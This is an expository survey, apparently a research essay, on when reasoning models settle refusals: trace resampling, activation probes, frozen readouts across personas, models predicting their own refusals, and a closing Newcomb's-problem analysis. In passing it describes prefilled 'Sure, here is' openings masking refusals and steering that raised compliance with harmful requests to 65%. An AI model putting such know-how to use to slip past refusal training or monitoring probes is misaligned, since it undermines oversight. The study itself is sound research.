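A simpler experiment shows how much the trace matters without locating the place. The researcher samples several traces for one request, then several responses from each complete trace. Let q be the probability of refusal given the prompt and a particular trace. The average of q over traces is the propensity p, and the variance of the outcome divides into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

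Var(q) is the variance between traces. The other term is the average variance within a trace, which comes from random draws after the trace ends.

Suppose half the traces lead to refusal 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The propensity is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Each trace's refusal probability q is 0.45 from the average, so the variance between traces is 0.45² = 0.2025. The variance within traces is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The trace accounts for 0.2025/0.25, or 81%, of the variance. If every trace led to refusal half the time, the propensity would still be 0.5, but the trace would account for none of the variance.

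The split also limits how much a researcher could gain by moving the readout from the end of the prompt to the end of the trace. At the end of the prompt, the best forecast for this request is 0.5 on every run, with an average squared error of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. At the end of the trace, a perfect readout would give 0.95 or 0.05, with an average squared error of 0.0475 and an AUROC of 0.95. The error falls by 0.2025, which equals the variance between traces.

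With only a few responses per trace, chance differences between traces make the trace seem to affect the outcome more than it does. In this example, five responses per trace would add 0.0475/5, or 0.0095, to the apparent variance between traces and raise the trace's share from 81% to 85%. The researcher can estimate that excess and subtract it.

The same formula works for a partial trace. The share settled is zero at the end of the prompt and, averaged over many runs, cannot fall as the trace gets longer. But in a single run, the probability of refusal can move towards 0.5 after being near 0 or 1.

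### Refusals in four reasoning models

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) applied both methods to four open models. Three had learned to reason by distillation, which means training on text from a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning that included reasoning about safety policies. They gathered 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and added 500 borderline prompts for the variance comparison. Each model generated five traces per prompt and five responses per trace, at temperature 0.6. A judge model without access to the trace then scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

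The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first among all the responses to a prompt and then among responses that shared a trace.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace nearly fixed the outcome only in GPT-OSS-20B. In the distilled models, the judge's score still varied a fair amount, though some of that variation may have come from how detailed or convincing the compliant responses were, which the score also measures.

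Some of the reduction would have appeared even if the traces had no effect, because a standard deviation from five responses tends to be smaller than one from 25. If a model refuses a request half the time whatever the trace, the standard deviation would average about 0.43 with five responses and 0.49 with 25. If it refuses 10% of the time, the averages would be about 0.17 and 0.27. This could explain part of the drop in the distilled models, but not a fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

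Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one prompt, the distilled Llama model wrote five reasoning traces, and the researchers sampled ten responses from each. Two traces led to full compliance all ten times, and the other three led to refusal all ten times. A readout at the end of the prompt would have given the same score for all five traces.

When a model refuses a prompt every time, the comparison is much less informative. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could settle the outcome during the trace and still reach the same one on every run. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper gets 408 each time, but may not have known the answer before starting. The low spread for GPT-OSS-20B is therefore compatible with the model working out its refusal afresh in each trace.

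#### Where the variation disappeared

To find where in the trace the outcome was settled, the researchers resampled ten continuations after each sentence in two of the models. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because outcomes varied widely across traces but hardly at all once a trace was complete. The spread in outcomes therefore had to start high and end near zero, so the informative result is how it changed in between.

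In the distilled Llama model, the spread collapsed early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually. The individual traces in the paper also change gradually, which suggests that the gradual curve doesn't just come from averaging many runs that each jumped at a different sentence.

The researchers then took opening sentences from the distilled Llama model's traces and sampled 15 continuations from each. For one prompt, one opening led to almost full compliance in all 15 continuations, while another with much the same meaning led to refusal every time. On prompts like this, the outcome is still open when the prompt ends but nearly certain after the first sentence of the trace.

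The same openings had broadly similar effects on the Qwen model, which was distilled from the same teacher as the Llama model. The Qwen model had never processed the Llama model's activations, so the words themselves must account for much of the effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the association between openings and outcomes from their teacher. They also think distillation might explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B, because a student can imitate the form of deliberation without its function. But the models also differ in size and many other ways, and the prompts are unusual, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation.

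### A choice that became readable only at the end

Unlike resampling, which shows when chance stops affecting the outcome, a probe shows when the outcome can be forecast from the activations. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained probes for whether an assistant following a group conversation speaks up or stays silent. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without a reasoning trace.

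Just before the reasoning began, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the text reached 0.631, and the difference was within the variation between test splits. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the trace, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

For comparison, the researchers needed a model that chose without reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B was unsuitable because, with reasoning off, it spoke up almost every time, including on 98.9% of the occasions that called for silence. They therefore used a version they had fine-tuned to choose directly. A probe on that version with reasoning off reached 0.997 at the same position, compared with 0.621 for the text.

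The gap between 0.664 and 0.997 reflects the fine-tuning as well as the absence of a trace, so it doesn't isolate the effect of switching off reasoning. The higher figure is to be expected, because the final activations at the end of the prompt determine the probability of the first output token. In the fine-tuned model that token is the choice, while in a reasoning model it only begins the trace.

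The weak forecast before reasoning comes from short excerpts that the researchers reconstructed, and the test along the trace used 196 examples. Before reasoning began, the probe had a modest advantage over the text on complete conversations, but the choice was still much easier to read at the end. A linear probe on a single token may also have missed information elsewhere in the trace.

### Answers settled long before the trace ends

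Research on multiple-choice questions suggests that this can happen. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their traces: an attention probe, which learns how to combine the activations of all the tokens so far; forced answering; and a separate language model that read the trace and reported any answer indicated there.

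Most questions in the MMLU-Redux benchmark test recall. On these, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, well before the reader of the text could identify an answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model keeps writing what looks like deliberation after its answer has become predictable. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Larger DeepSeek models generally had more predictable answers early on, probably because they could recall more.

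In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, an attention probe averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU across all positions in the trace, while single-token linear probes reached at most 32%, where guessing gives 25%. The flat stretch in Mendi and Bent's results might therefore reflect the limits of a single-token probe, although their task and model were different.

Goodfire also reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved only 33% of the tokens.

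#### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that produced the largest rise in the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the model tended to reach its answer in one step. The boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

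The researchers call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal because they barely change the probability of the final answer. They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. The comparison is uneven because the model could still use the intact earlier sentences in the first test, whereas in the second the researchers had removed everything after the boundary. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the later sentences can evidently influence the answer if they contain enough errors.

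Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer, and discarded those where the model was already right without it. This suits a study of what reasoning contributes, but it removes many cases in which the answer might already have been settled by the end of the prompt.

#### Choices among actions

The outcome can settle more gradually when a model is choosing an action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move around a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They forced it to choose among the four possible moves at nearly 100,000 points in its traces. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 over the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before stabilising, at a median of 49% of the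 way through the trace.

The model's preferred move stabilised a median of 523 tokens before the model explicitly stated its choice, in cases where the researchers could identify such a statement.

Okcu and colleagues identify the point of commitment in hindsight, as the last change of preference. Even a preference that flips at random has a last change, so finding one doesn't show that the preference settled. Better evidence is that changes became rarer, falling from 13.3% of the steps between measurements in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last tenth. Checking whether the outcome was still open at a given point would require resampling from that point.

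#### Forecasts of harmful responses

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used a similar method on harmful requests. They cut reasoning traces after each sentence, had the model respond from there, and labelled the response as safe, meaning a refusal, or unsafe. A linear probe on activations from the first 20 sentences could predict responses that came up to 50 sentences later.

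The text of the trace predicted refusals less well than the probe did. Some traces acknowledged that a request was illegal but still led to a harmful answer. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 score, which balances missed refusals against false alarms, was 69 out of 100. The text-based methods scored at most 52, and random guessing scored 27.

A score of 69 still leaves many errors. They might come from weaknesses in the probe or from outcomes that were not yet settled, and only resampling could show which.

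### Reading the next word instead of the answer

Suppose a model weighs answering against refusing in its reasoning trace and is about to write "I should refuse". A probe at the token just before that phrase might return a high score because the phrase is coming next, even if the model later rejects it and answers the request.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this confusion with puzzles with several candidate answers. They ran Qwen3.5-4B with its thinking mode off and asked it to write out its reasoning in the response. In runs that ended with the right answer, they found the first place where the model mentioned a wrong candidate before it had named the right one. They then trained two probes on the activations just before that mention, one to predict the next candidate and one to predict the final answer.

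The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 87% and 24%. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer, right 39% of the time four tokens before, and right 86% of the time one token before. A researcher who tested only the last of these positions could easily have mistaken a reading of the upcoming word for evidence of an earlier decision.

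To check that the probe could detect an answer, the researchers added an artificial signal for the answer to the activations. The probe detected this signal at a tenth of full strength, but it could have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form.

In an exploratory test, the researchers also copied in the activations from just before the mention of a different candidate. This changed the next candidate mentioned in 70% of runs, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone. The activations seemed to control what the model wrote next without much effect on its conclusion.

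#### A counterexample

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with thinking on, using an attention probe over the whole trace so far. Both the final answer and the next option were readable, but the final answer was much easier to read. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23.

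The upcoming word couldn't explain this result, because the researchers used only positions where the next option was not the final answer. The final-answer probe also did well before the trace had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time, so its accuracy didn't come just from detecting the correct answer.

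The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so any of them could have caused the reversal. The researchers tried a better-matched comparison, but some of the probes failed to train. For now, anyone who reports an answer readout from inside a trace should also test how well it predicts the next relevant word.

#### The same problem with refusal signals

The first word of a chat model's response often indicates whether it will refuse, if the model opens its refusals with a stock phrase, whereas a reasoning model's first word only begins its reasoning trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families on harmful requests. The refusal signal was similar in both while they processed the prompt, but in the reasoning models it fell at the first generated token.

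The fall might mark the point where the outcome starts to shift, which would fit the early collapse in the distilled Llama model. But Yang and colleagues found that the great majority of responses began with a word of agreement, even when the model eventually refused. The signal could have fallen partly because the model was about to write such a word, so the fall alone is poor evidence that the model will comply.

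*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal signal can also drop late. In several models with weak safety training, it stayed high for most of the trace and fell sharply at the last few tokens, so a high score in the middle of the trace did not guarantee a refusal. The researchers had trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. It may therefore have tracked harm rather than refusal, and stayed high while the model was discussing something harmful.

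### What the end of the prompt can settle

When repeated runs of a request produce both refusals and answers, a readout at the end of the prompt can at best estimate the probability of refusal. If the model refuses every time, the outcome is settled by the end of the prompt according to the resampling test. This shows that random sampling no longer changes the outcome, but the model may still need its reasoning trace to reach it, as in the multiplication example.

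To test whether the outcome is settled before the model reasons, a researcher can replace the reasoning trace with an empty one or one from another request. If the model still refuses, the activations from the prompt are probably enough to produce the refusal, and the readout could be detecting an outcome that doesn't depend on the reasoning. If the model no longer refuses, the readout may have forecast a conclusion that the model had yet to reach. In the grid experiment, Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision to another and found that the forced moves followed the transplanted text.

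If a model still refuses after its trace is replaced, the result is easier to interpret than if it stops refusing, because removing a trace can change how the model behaves in general. When Qwen3-8B reasoned, it wrongly spoke up in 23% of the conversations that called for silence, compared with 99% when it didn't reason. Mendi and Bent also found that replacing the removed part of a trace with neutral filler of the same length changed more choices than cutting the trace short. Keeping the first half of the real trace brought the choices back towards those the model made with full reasoning. The trace's content affected the choices, but a test without the filler would have overstated its effect.

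Within a single model, the outcome can be settled by the end of the prompt for some requests and only during the reasoning for others. On average across Yamaguchi and colleagues' full set of prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's scores hardly varied between runs of the same prompt, so a good readout at the end of the prompt could forecast most runs correctly. For the 32 prompts they resampled, the selection rule implies refusal rates of roughly 25% to 75%, so even a perfect readout at the end of the prompt would be right on at most about three-quarters of runs. On such prompts, a readout taken one sentence into the trace could often do much better in the distilled Llama model, but in GPT-OSS-20B it would have to be taken later.

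## Testing for a disposition that holds across requests and contexts

Even a perfect forecast of whether the model will refuse the chlorine translation applies to only one request in one context. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) groups refusal probes with other methods that predict properties of the current run. To find a standing disposition, a researcher has to vary both the request and the context.

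### Masked and mimicked refusals

On the simplest account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples. A glass in thick packing material would survive a blow, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hated the sound it makes when struck, and tore it apart every time they heard it, would mimic fragility by making the dish break whenever it was struck.

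A chat model's tendency to refuse can be masked or mimicked. If an app starts every response with "Sure, here is the translation", the model continues from those words and may translate the chlorine question even if it would otherwise have refused. The inserted words come after the prompt, so they don't change the activations at the end of the prompt or the probe's score. They mask a tendency that the probe may have measured correctly. A filter outside the model that returns a stock refusal to any message containing "chlorine" would mimic the tendency, because users would get refusals even if the model would have answered.

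System prompts are harder to classify. If one describes the user as a licensed chemist and the refusal rate falls to 10%, it may have masked the disposition or changed it. Some philosophers say the packed glass is disposed to break only if struck without the packing. A researcher doesn't need to settle this, but should state which contexts a claim covers, because "refuses under the default system prompt" and "refuses under any system prompt" need different tests.

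Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, propose that an object has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. One of their examples, as retold by Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, is a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle. The block isn't fragile, and a crystal glass that would survive one odd kind of fall still is. Vetter adds an object with a 99% chance of breaking every time it falls, and argues that the account should count individual outcomes. For a language model, this amounts to averaging the propensities:

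D = Σ w(x) p(x)

Here x ranges over requests of the relevant kind, each in its context, and the weights w(x) add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no clear standard for comparing proportions of infinitely many cases. Testers face the same difficulty in choosing w. The same model could have very different values of D depending on whether the toxic-gas questions come from chemistry homework or from would-be attackers. The average also hides how the propensity varies between requests, so the test has to record each propensity separately.

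### Freezing the readout

The researcher trains the readout on one set of requests, then fixes its layer, token position, weights and threshold. They then change the wording, the system prompt, the persona (the character the model plays) or the topic, one at a time. For each version, they record the score, sample many responses, and compare the score with the refusal rate. Some of the changes should alter the refusal rate, because if it never changed, a readout that always gave the same score would pass the test.

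Retraining the probe for each context would make it hard to tell changes in the model from changes in the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares retrained probes with a frozen probe for truth in Llama-3.1-8B, under 15 system prompts. Across pairs of system prompts that led the model to deceive at nearly the same rate, the AUROCs of retrained probes differed by a median of 0.335, while those of the frozen probe differed by 0.025. Under one system prompt, both probes were perfect on the kind of trial used for training, but on another kind the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

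A frozen readout can also mislead, because the direction it reads may come to represent something else. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that information a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end. The change mostly affected information relevant to the conversation. If a refusal score falls in a long role-play, the readout may have failed while the model's behaviour stayed the same. Only sampling more responses can show whether the behaviour changed.

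### Value conflicts on a shared axis

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu built a readout with one part that stays fixed across requests and another that varies. They studied conflicts between ten values, including helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and privacy. In one request, a user wants help knocking down a wasp nest that night, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. The system prompt could include a clause stating which value comes first, and the researchers could reverse that clause without changing the request. A judge model scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the readout was used to predict the difference between the scores.

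The prediction for values i and j is the priority margin:

m(i, j) = (λ(i) − λ(j)) · A h

Here h is the standardised activation vector, and A extracts its components along r shared directions. Each value has a loading λ, a list of r numbers that is the same for every request. A positive margin predicts that the response will favour value i.

Most of the results use r = 1, so A h is a single number. Suppose harmlessness has a loading of 0.5, honesty 0.1 and helpfulness −0.6, and the wasp request gives A h = 2. The margin for harmlessness over helpfulness is 1.1 × 2 = 2.2, which equals the margin for harmlessness over honesty (0.8) plus the margin for honesty over helpfulness (1.4). If a different request gave A h = −1, the margin for harmlessness over helpfulness would be −1.1, so the forecast would favour helpfulness.

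The loadings determine how each conflict lines up with the shared axis, while the activations for a particular request determine which value the readout favours, so the loadings are not a fixed ranking of the model's values. This separates what stays the same across requests from what the model computes for each one, but only within the readout. Che and Wu fitted the loadings to judged responses, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to ten separate numbers.

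#### Testing the loadings on new conflicts

To test whether the loadings generalise, Che and Wu built readouts for pairs of values without using any labels from those pairs. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. These readouts used activations from the whole response, so they weren't forecasts.

Readouts trained on other value pairs did nearly as well as readouts trained on the pair itself when the conflict involved helpfulness or autonomy. Conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy, gave weaker results. The shared axis seems mostly to contrast protective values with helpfulness and autonomy, a much simpler structure than ten values with their own priorities. When the researchers extrapolated from only ten pairs, just one of which included privacy, they ranked honesty and privacy in the wrong order.

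#### Forecasts from the end of the prompt

For three of the conflicts, Che and Wu also took readouts at the last prompt token in Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. They used labels from the target pair to fit the readout's coefficient on the shared axis and to choose the layer. The readout's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a bag-of-words classifier and 0.69 to 0.72 for a predictor that knew only which way the priority clause pointed. Word counts added almost nothing beyond the clause's direction, and the readout's score probably partly reflects the clause too.

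The transfer test is more informative. The researchers trained readouts on prompts that stated an explicit priority, froze them, and applied them under a plain assistant prompt that stated none. The readouts' AUROC was still 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier's fell to between 0.47 and 0.54, about chance. The readouts had therefore picked up more than the priority clause. But the kinds of conflict were the same as in training, so the test doesn't show whether the readouts transfer to new subjects as well as to a new context.

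As a benchmark, Che and Wu forecast each response from the outcomes of other runs of the same prompt, which directly estimates the model's propensity on that prompt. The readout at the end of the prompt performed well below this benchmark, while a readout over the full response came close to it. The prompt therefore determined more about the outcome than the prompt-end readout recovered.

None of this shows a general disposition to refuse. The study measured which value each response favoured, and outright refusals were rare (5 of 15,160 responses from Mistral-7B). In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a refusal direction left most of the predictive signal in place. The design could be adapted to refusal by assigning a loading to each reason for refusing, such as danger or copyright, and testing whether the loadings predict refusals when two reasons apply at once.

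### A preference probe under other personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether a readout still works when the model's persona changes. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, recorded which one the model chose to complete, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations at the token that closes the user's message. On new tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. With whole topics held out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

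All the probe's training data came from the default assistant persona. The researchers then prompted Gemma to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross, and measured each character's preferences. If the probe had learned only what the assistant prefers, it should predict a character's preferences no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The assistant's utilities correlated with the sadist's at −0.15, while the probe's predictions correlated with them at +0.24. The probe also beat this baseline for the other five characters.

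This is evidence that the personas share some machinery for preferences, though a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The result also looks fragile. In an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an assistant-trained probe had a correlation of −0.16 with the preferences of the same character in the same model, though it used a different token and different tasks. A probe trained on a villain persona reached 0.68.

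Probes also carried over the preferences of the persona they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71. Someone training a refusal probe could reasonably use several personas too.

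The probe's score changed with small changes in context. The researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether one sentence expressed a liking or a dislike for something. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the score rose more for the matching task than for any of the other 49 tasks.

#### Reading a persona at the end of the prompt

Under the assistant persona, the probe scored harmful tasks lower than benign ones. The sadist prompt reversed this in Gemma, but only when the researchers read the probe after a response that carried out the task. When they read it at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank but did not reverse. Qwen showed no reversal at either position.

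A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, suggests a possible reason. They steered Qwen 3 32B towards its assistant persona, but only while it was writing. Its activations on the user's messages hardly changed, as if the model represented the user the same way whichever persona it was about to adopt. A refusal readout meant to detect the persona may therefore work better at the template token where the model's turn begins.

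The preference direction also affects refusal. Adding it to Gemma's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some benign requests. Gilg and colleagues could not control Qwen's choices with the same method, so the causal evidence comes only from Gemma.

### The weights, the persona or the pair

A disposition to refuse can belong to the model's weights alone or to the weights together with the persona prompt that sets the character the model plays. A persona prompt is part of the input, so the full pattern of responses across personas, such as refusing as an assistant and complying as a sadist, belongs to the weights. The narrower pattern under one fixed persona prompt belongs to the weights and that prompt together, because a different model could respond differently to the same prompt.

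*EigenBench* (2025) combined five commercial models with five persona prompts, including "utilitarian" and "corporate", and scored the values each combination displayed. The persona prompt explained 79% of the variance and the model 21%, which gives a rough idea of how much each can matter. Other models and personas would give different figures, since five personas written to be different will probably vary more than five assistants trained for similar work.

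Beckmann and Butlin think of personas as coherent sets of dispositions that certain directions in the activations make available. They ask which entity, if any, in a language model counts as a mind. One of their candidates is the set of a model's mechanisms that operate whenever a given persona is active, which is close to treating the model and persona together as the owner. They also describe other researchers' work in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character did not refuse them. Naming a character in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has taken on the character's dispositions.

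Fine-tuning can put a persona into the weights, and the evidence is mixed on whether a probe trained on one persona can then predict another's preferences. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen to be a sadist. Predictions from a probe trained on the assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and predictions from a probe trained on the sadist correlated at only 0.05 with the assistant's. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model beat the similarity baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters. The researchers chose the best layer for each character, which makes this an easier test than applying a completely frozen readout.

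A readout that predicts refusal only under the assistant persona supports a claim about the model's weights in that role. If its scores also track refusal rates under other personas, it probably reflects something about how the weights control refusal more generally.

### Asking models to predict their own refusals

Another way to look for a stable pattern is to ask the model whether it will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Each model predicted in one conversation whether it would refuse a request, then received the request in a fresh conversation. The prediction could not have been based on a decision made in the second conversation, because that conversation hadn't started. A correct prediction must have depended on something the two conversations shared, such as the weights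 or the content of the request.

Prediction accuracy was 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. It dropped to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, so confidence did not always help identify errors.

High accuracy doesn't require self-knowledge here. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, and reports refusal rates of 0.3% at the middle level and 57% at the next one up. If models refused everything at the top level and nothing at the bottom two, someone who always guessed "refuse" for the top two levels and "comply" for the rest would be right about 93% of the time. The experiment did not test whether one model could predict another's refusals equally well, as Karvonen and colleagues'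 small models could on a different task.

The responses are more direct evidence of stable boundaries. The Claude models gave the same result for all wordings of 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. These figures can't separate the effect of wording from chance, because each wording usually received only one response. A request with a 0.5 probability of refusal in every wording would produce three matching results only a quarter of the time. Sampling several responses to each wording would let researchers separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to chance, as with reasoning traces.

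Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that real ambiguity is rare. But all but a few requests had only three responses each, so their refusal rates could only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%.

### What the pattern of scores would show

Suppose a researcher trains three readouts on toxic-gas requests under the assistant persona, and all three return 0.9 for the chlorine translation. The table shows invented results for five versions of the request.

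| Version | Refusal rate | Detector for the word "chlorine" | Local readout of propensity | General readout of propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase that says "the gas from mixing these cleaners" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Original, with a system prompt for a chemistry translator | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Original, with a villain persona | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
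| Translation of a whole copyrighted song | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The word detector fails when either the wording or the system prompt changes. A detector for harmful content would work after the paraphrase but fail after the system prompt changes, because the request is just as harmful as before. The local readout passes both tests but fails on the new persona and topic. Passing both is good evidence that it measures propensity near its training data. Only success in the last column would support a claim about a general disposition, and real results would need many requests in each row.

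None of the columns would show that the model had decided by the end of the prompt, because that evidence has to come from within runs.

The local readout can be right about the chlorine request even though it fails on the song. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are u + v, where u reflects physical danger and v reflects copyright. In the toxic-gas training set, v is always −1, so a probe can learn u − 1 and get every propensity right. The chlorine request has u = 3.2, which gives log-odds of 2.2 and a propensity of 0.90. The song has u = −3 and v = 4, so its true log-odds are 1 and its propensity is 0.73, but the probe computes u − 1 = −4, which gives a score of about 0.02.

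Something like this may explain why Son and colleagues' probes for "I don't know" refusals did poorly on safety refusals. The probes could have accurately detected one cause of refusal without containing any information about the other.

The model in this example still has a general pattern of refusal, because the same formula covers gases and songs. If a frozen readout fails on a new topic, that is evidence that the readout missed the pattern, but not that the model lacks one. The researcher could sample responses on both topics to establish how the model behaves, then train a new probe on data in which danger and copyright vary independently.

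## Working out what the predictor has read in a Newcomb problem

Newcomb's problem specifies how often the predictor is right, but not how it makes its predictions. A good record could come from a feature of the player's situation, from the player's standing disposition, or from a choice the player has already made. A refusal score could likewise come from any of these three sources. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking both are incomplete, and that considering how the predictor makes the prediction leads to a more complete argument. Pollock thinks this argument supports a form of causal decision theory. Other theories of rational choice give different advice, which in some cases depends on what the predictor has read.

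### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever choice the player makes. The player's expected winnings, given each choice, are

one box: 1,000,000q

both boxes: 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

The two expected payoffs are equal when q = 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss for taking one box to have the higher one. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, use a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which gives an expected $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

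A predictor may be better at forecasting one choice than the other. Let a be the probability that the closed box is full if the player takes only that box, and b the probability that it is full if the player takes both. One box has the higher expected value when

1,000,000a > 1,000 + 1,000,000b, or a − b > 0.001

The important quantity is therefore how much the choice reveals about the box, and the predictor's overall accuracy can be a poor measure of it. If 90% of players take one box, a predictor who forecasts one box for everybody is right 90% of the time. But the box is always full, so a and b are both 1, and anyone who takes both boxes gets an extra $1,000.

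The probabilities must also reflect everything the player knows. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose 90% of each group follow the tendency, the groups are equal in size, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. The predictor is then right 90% of the time, and a player who has no idea of their own nationality should expect $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both. A player who knows she is Scottish also knows that the box is full, so she gets $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both, and the predictor's 90% accuracy gives her no reason to take only one.

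The average can mislead in the other direction too. If a predictor is 99% accurate about one player in 2,000 and tosses a coin for the other 1,999, its overall accuracy is about 0.5002, which is below the break-even point. But a player who knew they were the exception would expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

### Three theories of rational choice

Evidential decision theory recommends the choice with the highest conditional expected value, which is the calculation above. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, write it as

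EEV(A) = Σ P(O | A) V(O)

where A is an option, O ranges over the possible outcomes and V(O) is the value of an outcome. Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability with the probability that O would result if the player chose A:

CEV(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) V(O)

The arrow stands for "if the player chose A, O would result", with the past held fixed. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the choice can't affect its contents. If the player thinks the box is full with probability m, the expected value of taking only that box is $1,000,000m, and the expected value of taking both is $1,000,000m + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever the value of m. Causal theorists accept that players who take one box usually end up richer, but they say the game rewards irrationality.

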